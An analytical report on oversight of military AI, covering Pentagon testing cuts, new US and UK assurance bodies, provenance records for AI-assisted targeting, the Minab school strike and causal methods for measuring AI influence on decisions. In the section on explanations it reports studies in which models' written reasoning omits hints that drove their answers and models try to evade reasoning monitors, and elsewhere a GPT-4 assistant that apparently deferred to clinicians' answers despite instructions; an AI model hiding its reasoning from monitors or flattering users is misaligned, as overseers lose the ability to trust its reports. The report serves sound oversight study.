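GAO's June 2026 audit found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. Staff have an interest in saying this after their office was cut, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on their opinion. For example, the office's access to test data was disrupted for about two months when the department stopped a support contract. The reorganisation also affected the major programmes that the law requires the office to oversee, which is hard to reconcile with the memo's promise to protect that work.

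The internal review might contain some of the answers, but it isn't public. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress asked for the analysis behind the cuts and said the department had provided no justification by May 2026. They also pointed to a newer law requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. By 31 July 2026 the office had taken its annual reports off its public website, and the two members urged the department to restore them. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). People with a department access card can still read them, so the removal mainly affects outsiders trying to judge the testers' work.

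Schmidt and Guertin (2025) argue in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that such cuts can slow the adoption of new technology, because commanders hesitate to use systems whose limits nobody has documented. They were the office's last two directors before the reorganisation, so they are hardly neutral. They accept that automation could make scarce testers more productive, but think the department is cutting people before the tools to replace them are reliable.

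### New American bodies and the British market

Congress authorised more evaluation for fiscal 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the text of the main provision in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to set up a team to assess AI models. The team must finish a standard assessment framework by June 2027, and the department must use it to assess every major AI system by January 2028. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the team exists.

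Even if it does, it may never look at the launcher tool. Part of the law's definition of a major AI system is that it has at least 500 users a year, and the cell has ten analysts. The requirement could therefore miss a tool that helps a few people choose targets, even though it covers a drafting assistant used by thousands of office workers.

The law also puts the head of CDAO in charge of the team, although that office has struggled to staff its existing oversight work and is also responsible for spreading AI through the department. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the office announced a task force that places technical experts in operational units to speed up the use of generative AI. Those experts may be the first to hear when a tool fails, but their job is to get people to use it.

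A second body, the AI Futures Steering Committee, was due to be set up by 1 April 2026 to prepare policy for systems more advanced than today's. It must meet at least every three months. Public sources don't make clear whether it has begun, but AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) shows that the department must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. Lawfare describes separate duties for intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems work and to set testing standards according to risk.

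Britain has similar shortages but relies more openly on outside firms. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) reviewed public documents and conducted 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. They found that intelligence agencies, which adopted AI early, do most of their assurance (evaluating systems and communicating the results) themselves. The armed forces had "pockets of excellence" but lacked technical staff and secure computing, and several interviewees said outside providers were essential. Interviews can also reveal incentives that policy documents would not. One interviewee said that colleagues saw assurance as standing still and thinking, and valued it less than delivery.

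Buying in expertise can fill a gap quickly, but someone inside the organisation still has to judge the work. One interviewee hoped that the government would set the thresholds, contractors would test against them, and the government would then validate the system. That last step needs skilled staff or another contractor. Police interviewees said they kept returning to the same few vetted companies because secrecy prevented them from explaining their needs to the wider market. If those companies also want to sell AI systems, their independence needs checking too.

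Karner and colleagues collected opinions about maturity, while GAO counted posts and unfinished efforts, so comparing their findings can't show whether British defence is better prepared than the Pentagon. Karner and colleagues also aimed to help a market grow, so they may give more attention to the benefits of outside testing than to the alternative of hiring more officials.

### Scores and predictions

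Officials often want a number for each unit so that they can compare units. Some findings are already numbers, such as how many trained analysts were on duty, and two assessors with the same roster should agree on them. Judgements about authority or incentives are less reliable. Suppose two assessors visit 20 units and judge whether analysts in each can stop the tool in practice. Each assessor passes 16 units, and they reach the same verdict on 16 of the 20. They agree 80 per cent of the time, but two assessors who each passed 80 per cent of units at random would agree 68 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

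Assessors will agree more often if the scale refers to events, such as whether an analyst stopped the tool in an exercise and her supervisor accepted the delay, than if it refers to a "strong safety culture". But agreement isn't enough, because assessors could agree perfectly on the number of training certificates and learn very little about skill. At the National Academies workshop, Laura Weidinger recommended checking findings with several different kinds of assessment, and agreement among interviews, logs and an exercise would be reassuring. Assessors should avoid an overall average because it can hide a weakness that matters when the tool goes wrong. A unit that scores 5 out of 5 on six factors and 1 on authority to stop the tool still averages 4.4.

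There is little public evidence on whether poor scores predict failures. The inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found missing equipment and poor training, but investigators look for such problems after an accident, and nobody knows how many other batteries had the same problems without a similar accident. GAO's finding about the test office also concerns a risk and includes no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because the office that would have documented one has fewer people to do so.

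Serious failures are also too rare for a quick statistical test. Suppose assessors rate 20 units as weak and 20 as sound, and over the next year three units have a serious failure, all of them rated weak. If the ratings had no relation to failure, this would still happen about 12 per cent of the time. Assessors would need several years of data, or far more units, to be confident that the ratings predicted failure.

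Assessors can check sooner by looking at more frequent mistakes. The launcher cell can already measure these by planting known false flags in its weekly images. If several units did the same, assessors could see within a few months whether units with too few analyst-hours let more of the planted flags through, and whether ratings from interviews and exercises improved on predictions from staffing figures alone.

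## Reconstructing the AI's part in a decision from records

A unit can use trials and planted flags to learn how often its analysts make mistakes with a tool. After a bad decision, though, investigators need to know what happened in that case. They should ask what the AI produced, whether anyone saw and used it, and whether the decision would have been different without it, because "Did the AI cause this?" is too broad to answer.

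Suppose the commander sends a drone to photograph a suspected rocket launcher, and the drone finds a lorry loaded with pipes. The tool's log can show investigators that it flagged the lorry at 14:05. This is about the strongest evidence they can get, because software can save its own output as it runs. The log may also show that an analyst opened the image for nine seconds and clicked "accept". The flag was therefore on her screen, but she may have decided independently that the lorry was a launcher. No log can show what the commander would have done without the flag, because that never happened. To estimate it, evaluators need counterfactual tests, which compare decisions made with and without the tool.

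### What to record

A provenance record links a decision to the model version, data and outputs behind it, and to the people who saw them. The example below, again invented, shows what an adequate record for the launcher cell might look like.

| Item | What the cell stores | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The image and the date the satellite took it | Nobody notices that the image was months old |
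| Model | Version, threshold and other settings | Investigators blame the current version for an old one's mistake |
| Output | The flag and its confidence score | Investigators have to rely on memory |
| Automatic checks | Which checks ran, their results, and which ones someone had switched off | A missing warning looks like a clean result |
| Screen | What the analyst saw | A score of 0.71 may have appeared as "high" |
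| Analyst's work | Time spent, other sources opened, edits and stated reasons | A careful review looks the same as a quick click |
| Alternatives | Other sites and options considered | The chosen site looks like the only candidate |
| Approval | Who approved which version of the recommendation, and when | Several people think somebody else checked it |
| Outcome | What the drone found, or that nobody looked | The cell can't learn from its mistakes |

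The cell should save the output itself, not only the means to reproduce it. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next day, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version by the time anyone investigates. For a language model, the record should also include the full prompt and any documents the model retrieved. The Pentagon already gives its programmers similar advice. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends logging prompts, model outputs and the actions of AI agents, and keeping each version of a prompt.

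Software can collect most of this without slowing anyone down, but recording the analyst's reasons takes up her time. If she spends 20 seconds writing a reason for each of the day's 585 flags, that takes more than three hours. Asking for reasons only when she rejects a flag would save time, but it would encourage her to accept flags. The software could instead pick one flag in ten at random and ask for a reason whichever way she decides, which would take about 20 minutes a day. She should write each reason before anyone knows the outcome, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember their reasons differently.

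### Following one flag to the commander

At 14:05 the tool flags a vehicle in a 19-day-old image, with a confidence score of 0.71. At 14:31 an analyst accepts the flag and types "possible launcher, partly under trees". The record is complete so far because everything has happened inside one program.

She then copies her sentence into the cell's evening document, without the flag's number, the score or the date of the image. The shift leader asks a language model to condense 40 entries into a page, and the model shortens "possible launcher" to "launcher". A neighbouring unit received the same flag, and its summary mentions the launcher too. The head of the cell reads both summaries and thinks two sources agree, although both summaries come from the same flag on one old image.

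Some of the commander's staff aren't cleared to see the original image. To put the summary on their network, the cell has to remove anything that might reveal what the satellite can do, and it removes the link to the image as well. At 18:00 the head of the cell briefs the commander aloud. The commander asks how sure the analysts are and is told "pretty sure", but nobody writes this down.

The image was more than 14 days old, and the software has a warning for images that old. The cell switched the warning off in the spring because it appeared on a third of the images and people had stopped reading it. An investigator who doesn't know this will find no warning in the record and may assume that the image was recent.

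Most of these breaks are fairly simple to repair. The software can attach the flag's number whenever somebody copies the text, and a summary can list the numbers of all the entries it draws on, so that two reports of one flag count once. On the less secret network, a reference number with no meaning of its own would let a cleared investigator find the original. Switching off a warning should create an entry with a name, a reason and an end date. The spoken briefing is harder, because a two-line note written afterwards by the head of the cell gives only her version. A recording would be more accurate, though people may speak less frankly if they know about it.

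### Why an explanation can't replace the record

Pentagon guidance distinguishes traceability, transparency and explanation, which people often confuse. A decision is traceable if somebody can follow it back to the data and model version behind it. A system is transparent if the people who need to know about it can find out things such as what it was trained on and where it fails. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output. The launcher tool could have a perfect log and a detailed model card even if nobody, including its developer, could explain why it gave the lorry a score of 0.71.

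Language models make the distinction harder to see because they will produce reasons for anything. If the supplier adds a language model that writes "flagged because of a visible launch tube", that sentence is another output, and it may not describe what produced the flag. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what produced the output.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

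Both models are now old, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The questions also didn't require much written work. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was so hard that they had to work through it in writing. A model's written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence, especially on hard tasks, but an investigator can't assume it is complete.

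The cell should keep the model's explanation in the record and label it as model output. An analyst can check parts of it, for instance by looking for the launch tube or opening a report the model cites. The analyst's own stated reasons call for some caution too, since people give sincere explanations that leave out what influenced them.

### What the rules require

Intelligence Community Directive 206, issued in 2015, requires US intelligence analysts to cite the sources of the reports they circulate and to describe how good those sources are. If the launcher cell followed this practice in its evening document, the flag's origin would still be recorded after the analyst copied her sentence. But the directive covers finished analysis, so an analyst can cite the right satellite image without recording that a tool pointed her to it, what score the tool gave it or how long she looked at it.

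A newer rule does require records about AI, but to document how software was built and tested. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". The record goes into a package of evidence about the software. If a programmer uses a language model to write the code that draws flags on the analyst's screen, the team has to record which model it was. This requirement doesn't apply when the shift leader uses the same model to condense 40 entries for the commander.

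The instruction also requires military organisations to monitor how AI-enabled capabilities perform in operation. That could reveal that the launcher tool is getting worse in snow, but it wouldn't show an investigator what the tool contributed to one flight. Extending the existing requirement to operational decisions seems feasible, since the department already accepts that it needs to know which model wrote its code.

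### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation say some staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. Most of what is known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials like these.

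The origin of the mistake is the best-documented part. The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and walls had separated it from the base by 2017. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database for developing targets. That database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entries. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database with the information that could have saved the school.

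Less is known about what the AI produced. Staff entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. An algorithm may have ranked the site highly, or a planner may have picked it from a list on Maven's screen. Maven is a large platform, so "Maven recommended it" could describe either. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

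The language model Claude was also part of the system. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. War on the Rocks describes a larger role for Claude in the campaign, generating and prioritising targets. Neither account connects Claude to the school.

Officials in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since software can do everything its contract requires while its users believe it does more.

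If so, the system influenced people by not giving a warning. A log of outputs would not show this, so the record should list the automatic checks that did not run. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built a function into Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies.

There may also have been real warnings. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. If so, some people were waiting for an alert that others had bypassed. The names and times attached to each alert would show who knew about it and when.

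It is even harder to say whether AI changed the decision. People who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* thought it had not. They have a good case. The database already described the site as military, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so planners working by hand could easily have chosen the same building. But target lists had traditionally taken staff hours to prepare, and with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Someone with more time might have looked at a recent image and noticed the football pitch.

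Other safeguards were missing too. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Military doctrine also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called vetting. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but public accounts don't show whether this site was among them. The officials describe an accumulation of small failures, and it would be a mistake to single out the AI merely because it is the newest factor.

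| Question | What is reported | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI produce? | The site became a recommended target after staff fed it into Maven | Maven's saved output, with any ranking and the settings in use |
| Did people see and use it? | Some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to catch old data | Screen records, alert logs and interviews |
| Did it change the decision? | Sources disagree | Tests in which planners work on the same data with and without Maven |

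Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. His statement addresses who approves strikes, but not what information the people who approved the Minab school strike had.

Investigators inside the Pentagon can probably find out much more than the public can. The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran* reports that such investigations include interviews and a review of radio transmissions and targeting data. The general in charge came from outside Central Command and submitted the findings in April. Public accounts don't show whether the evidence includes Maven's logs or whether anyone preserved them.

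Access to the evidence is another problem. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that analysts finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a broad review of all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Keeping witnesses' accounts separate can protect an investigation, but the military could have warned other planners about old database entries without releasing any interviews.

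The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. As of early December, the report appears not to have been made public. AP (2026) published its own reconstruction more than 120 days after the strike. Journalists can work from satellite images, but they can't see what was on a planner's screen.

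Some conclusions don't depend on what the AI did. In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to take every feasible step to check what it was aiming at, the Los Angeles Times reports. They said this "went beyond negligence". An attacker has that duty whether or not a system such as Maven produced its target list.

### Testimony to Congress

Witnesses had the strike in mind when a human rights commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reports. She argued that the person who approves a strike often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. In the launcher cell, the entry "approved, 18:04" would be the same whether the commander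 had compared three images or had only heard "pretty sure".

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex AI system arrived at a recommendation. This mainly limits how well an audit can explain the recommendation. Even if nobody can work out why a model ranked one site above another, the unit can save the ranking and record who looked at it.

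Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved, which the law doesn't specifically require. A yes-or-no answer would soon mean little, because AI will have been involved in some way with almost every target. Reporting what the AI produced and who relied on it would be more useful. The Pentagon would also need somewhere to store this information. Its inspector general reported in May that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm.

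Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked how much, if at all, the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He also warned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can help verify intelligence and spot changes in images. The Minab case supports both points. Software that compared old and new pictures of the site might have detected the new walls.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, all from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None came from the Pentagon or a supplier, so none of them could say what data Maven logs. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI often becomes public through journalists and whistleblowers.

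### A traceability drill

A unit doesn't have to wait for a disaster to find out whether its records are good enough. It can ask outsiders to reconstruct some ordinary decisions. For the launcher cell, two reviewers from another unit, with the right clearances, would take a random sample of last month's drone flights. For each flight they would have half an hour to establish eight facts from the records alone:

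- which image the recommendation came from, and how old it was
- which version of the model processed it
- what the tool produced
- what the analyst's screen showed
- who saw the output
- what people changed on the way to the commander
- who approved the flight
- what the drone found

The reviewers work separately and are not allowed to question the analysts, who might have left by the time of a real investigation. Reviewers should write "can't tell" when the records don't contain the answer. If they reach different answers, the flight counts as a failure, because investigators couldn't rely on those records. The half-hour limit matters because a commander who has just hit the wrong building may have another strike planned for that evening.

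A strict pass criterion would be no failures in a random sample of 59 flights. If one flight in 20 were impossible to reconstruct, a sample of that size would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049), so a result with no failures is good evidence that the true share is lower. To allow one failure with the same confidence, a unit has to sample 93 flights. Reviewing 59 flights takes about 59 hours of reviewers' time in total, which is feasible a few times a year but not every week.

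By starting from flights rather than the tool's log, the reviewers can also find decisions in which the AI's part is missing from the record. They should closely examine any flight that apparently involved no AI. They can also trace a few flags forward from the log to see whether rejected ones reappear later in somebody's summary.

Complete records can still be wrong. To check, the cell can hold an exercise in which an observer notes what people look at and say, and then compare those notes with the reviewers' reconstruction from the records. A confident wrong answer should count as worse than "can't tell", because it would misdirect a real investigation.

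Reviewers also need records from outside the cell. If they had checked only the official database entry for Minab, they could have traced the target back to a military facility without finding the 2019 remark, which was in another system. For some of the sampled sites, they should therefore also search the other databases and public maps for information about the place that never reached the commander.

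## Measuring whether the AI changed the decision

To find out whether a flag changed the commander's decision, evaluators have to compare that decision with the one the same people would have made without the tool. The difference is the tool's *causal influence*, and even complete records can't show it. If the commander would have sent the drone anyway, the flag had no influence, however many people saw it.

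In each case, evaluators can observe the decision made with the AI or the one made without it, but not both. They can estimate the average difference over many cases, and that average puts some limits on what could have happened in a single case.

Evaluators also have to specify what "without the AI" means. If they hide the tool's flag from an analyst but still let the tool choose which image she opens, they measure only the flag's influence. Without the tool, she would probably never have seen that image.

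### Why agreement doesn't show influence

When people agree with a tool, it hasn't necessarily influenced them, because they may have reached the same conclusion by themselves. A court experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much agreement rates can misstate a tool's influence. Officials there decide whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must pay cash bail. The county introduced the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. The scores lead to a recommendation, which officials saw in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

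In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data from the experiment. Officials' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when they saw it and in about 70 per cent when they didn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

The overall rate of cash bail is just as misleading, because the advice raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, and the two effects almost cancelled out. By the counts in the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), officials required cash in 25.6 per cent of cases with the advice and 25.2 per cent without it. When the formula recommended cash bail, officials imposed it in 52 per cent of cases if they saw the recommendation and 43 per cent if they didn't. When it recommended release on a signature, they imposed cash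 bail in 11 per cent of cases if they saw the recommendation and 15 per cent if they didn't. Evaluators can detect these effects only if they still run the tool in the cases where they withhold its advice, and then compare cases in which it recommended the same thing.

An analyst's disagreement with the tool can also hide its influence on her. For example, she might put the chance of a launcher at 10 per cent, then raise it to 45 per cent after seeing the tool's estimate of 90 per cent. She may still reject the flag, even though the tool has greatly changed her estimate.

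### Asking for a judgement before and after the advice

The most direct method is to ask the analyst for her estimate, show her the advice and ask again. Researchers then calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an analyst first puts the chance that a launcher is present at 40 per cent, the tool puts it at 80 per cent, and she settles on 60. The weight she gave the tool's advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it in full. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a final answer close to the model's can follow either a large revision or a small one, and this measure distinguishes the two.

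The weight of advice formula works badly when the advice is close to the analyst's first estimate. If she starts at 78, sees advice of 80 and ends at 84, the weight is 3, though she hardly changed her mind. If she starts at 80, the same as the advice, the formula divides by zero. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a version that always stays between 0 and 1 but ignores direction. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 80, it gives 0.25 whether the analyst moves towards the advice, to 50, or away from it, to 20.

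A weight also measures a change in belief, which may not change the decision. If the cell recommends a drone flight whenever the chance of a launcher is above 50 per cent, the move from 40 to 60 changes the recommendation, but it would not if the threshold were 70 per cent. An analyst who moves from 48 to 51 after advice of 78 has given the advice a weight of only 0.1, yet under the 50 per cent rule this small move changes the recommendation.

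The calculation assumes that she would have stayed at 40 without the advice. People often revise an estimate just because someone asks them to look again, so some analysts should give two estimates with no advice in between. If their average estimate rises from 40 to 45, the advice accounts for only 15 points of her 20-point change. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do it again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They gave the AI's estimates an average weight of 0.51. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, an expert went from a right classification to a wrong one when the AI was also wrong. The study had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so some of those 38 changes might have happened anyway.

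Asking for a first judgement can also alter the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of dogs and an AI's findings. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the findings rarely revised it. They were less likely to agree with the AI than colleagues who saw the findings from the start, whether or not the AI was right. The launcher cell's tool shows flags together with images, so asking for a first judgement would probably make the tool look less influential than it is in normal use.

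A language model's advice may also be influenced by the person's own answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, clinicians pasted in their own answers along with the case. The model had been told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. This finding was exploratory, but it means that agreement might come from the model following the person. Evaluators can avoid the problem by generating and saving the advice before the model receives the analyst's answer.

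### Withholding the advice at random

Testers can measure the tool's influence without asking analysts for a first judgement by giving its advice in some cases and not in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they run an exercise with 400 possible launcher sites. In a random 200, analysts work with the tool and recommend action at 120 sites, or 60 per cent. In the other 200, they work without it and recommend action at 90, or 45 per cent. Because the sites were assigned at random, the difference of 15 percentage points is an estimate of the tool's average influence. If the cases are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. To find out whether the additional recommendations were right, testers also need sites where they know the answer, as in the trials with planted errors.

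Random assignment is not enough if analysts in the group without the tool get AI advice some other way. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes an online forecasting game in which 69 people could sometimes consult a personal AI as well as the official adviser. When consulting the personal AI took an extra step, some participants didn't bother, some completed the step, and some tried and failed. Analysts on a classified network can't easily open a commercial chatbot, but they can ask a colleague who can see the tool's flags.

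Advice in one case must also not affect decisions in other cases. This is hard to guarantee, because an analyst who has just seen the tool flag a lorry beside a barn may look harder at the next barn, even without a flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues made the assumption more credible by analysing only each person's first arrest in the study. Withholding advice can also affect later decisions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses a design that can detect such effects. It varies whether people receive advice in six tasks and then measures how readily they accept it in two more. The launcher cell could assign whole shifts, rather than individual cases, to work with or without the tool, which would keep most of the spillover within a shift. But 20 shifts give much less information than 400 independent cases.

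Testers should count "I don't know" answers and requests for more information as well as yes and no. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to faulty AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points and accuracy by about 18. In the launcher cell, an analyst who isn't sure can ask for another image. If the tool mainly leads unsure analysts to reject confidently instead of asking, the number of recommendations might not change, and a test that counts only recommendations could miss the effect.

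A milder option is to delay the advice. Some analysts first decide without the tool, then see its output ten minutes later and can revise. Comparing their first decisions with those of analysts who had the tool from the start shows how it influenced those decisions, and nobody has to make a final decision without it. This method doesn't work for decisions that must be made within ten minutes.

### Replaying a case with different output

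Evaluators can also take a past case, restore the information that analysts had at the time, and change only what the tool produced. Suppose 40 analysts from other units review the old image in which the tool mistook a lorry for a launcher. Half of them, chosen at random, see the original flag with its score of 0.71, and 14 of those 20 call the object a launcher. The other 20 see the image without the flag, and six of them call it a launcher. The flag raised the share of analysts who made the error by 40 percentage points, though the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12 to 68 points.

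Evaluators can find out which part of the output affects decisions by changing one thing at a time. They might show the score as "high" to one group and as 0.71 to another, or move the site from first to fifth on the list. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) randomly varied the recommendation algorithm between participants, who each made 25 decisions in a hypothetical hiring task. Participants did better with recommendations designed to add to what they knew than with ones optimised for the hiring decision. Two tools could therefore be equally accurate but influence people differently.

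Replay depends on participants not recognising the case, finding the altered output believable, and behaving roughly as they would on a real shift. Recognition is a serious problem after a disaster. No American planner could now assess the school in Minab without knowing what happened there. Investigators would have to use similar, lesser-known sites with the same kind of outdated database entry, and the results would describe planners in general, not the ones who chose that target.

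### What the average implies about one decision

In the exercise described earlier, analysts recommended action in 60 per cent of cases with the tool and 45 per cent without it. An investigator might pick one of the recommendations made with the tool and ask how likely it is that the analyst would not have made it without the tool. The 15-point difference is the average effect over all cases, including those in which nobody recommended action, so it does not answer the investigator's question.

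In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first appeared in 2000), Tian and Pearl call this quantity the *probability of necessity*. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a possible cause, given that both occurred. They show that even a perfect experiment usually gives only a range for it.

To see why, imagine 100 cases and sort them by what the analyst would do with the tool and without it. Sixty must lead to a recommendation with the tool and 45 without it. Many combinations fit those totals, and these are the two extremes:

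| What the analyst would do | Least influence | Most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend either way | 45 | 5 |
| Recommend only with the tool | 15 | 55 |
| Recommend only without the tool | 0 | 40 |
| Recommend in neither case | 40 | 0 |

Let *a* be the number of cases in which she recommends action only with the tool, and *b* the number in which she does so only without it. She recommends action in 15 more cases with the tool than without it, so *a* = 15 + *b*. Since *b* can't be negative, *a* is at least 15. With the tool, she makes no recommendation in 40 cases, so *b* is at most 40 and *a* at most 55. Dividing *a* by the 60 recommendations made with the tool gives a probability between 25 per cent (15/60) and about 92 per cent (55/60).

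With *p*₁ as the rate with the tool and *p*₀ as the rate without it, the general formula is:

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Running more cases would make the two rates more precise, but it wouldn't close the gap between the bounds. With only 200 cases in each group, the lower bound is uncertain, ranging from about 9 to 38 per cent.

The answer is exactly 25 per cent if the tool never leads an analyst to drop a recommendation that she would otherwise have made, because *b* is then zero and only the column for least influence remains possible. Statisticians call this assumption *monotonicity*. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) acknowledges that it may not hold in practice. It looks doubtful for the launcher tool, since a low score could easily deter an analyst from recommending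 a site. The assumption is more plausible if investigators consider only the cases in which the tool recommended action. For the Dane County cases in which an official saw the formula's recommendation of cash bail and required cash, the lower bound on how often the advice made the difference is 16 per cent and the upper bound is 100 per cent.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to something more than doubled the risk of harm. The lower bound explains why, because if *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀, the probability of necessity must be above 50 per cent. In the launcher exercise the rate rose by only a third, so an investigator can't conclude that the tool more likely than not made the difference, but can't rule it out either.

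*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows in general that facts about the case can narrow these bounds. Suppose half the sites in the exercise have recent images and half have old ones. With recent images, analysts recommend action in 80 per cent of cases whether or not they have the tool. With old images, they recommend it in 40 per cent of cases with the tool and 10 per cent without it. The overall rates are still 60 and 45 per cent, but the probability is now between 0 and 25 per cent for a recommendation based on a recent image, and between 75 and 100 per cent for one based on an old image. The investigator can therefore say something useful about the 19-day-old image of the lorry, provided the exercise recorded how old each image was. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) also narrows the bounds, by using whatever researchers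 know about which factors affect which others.

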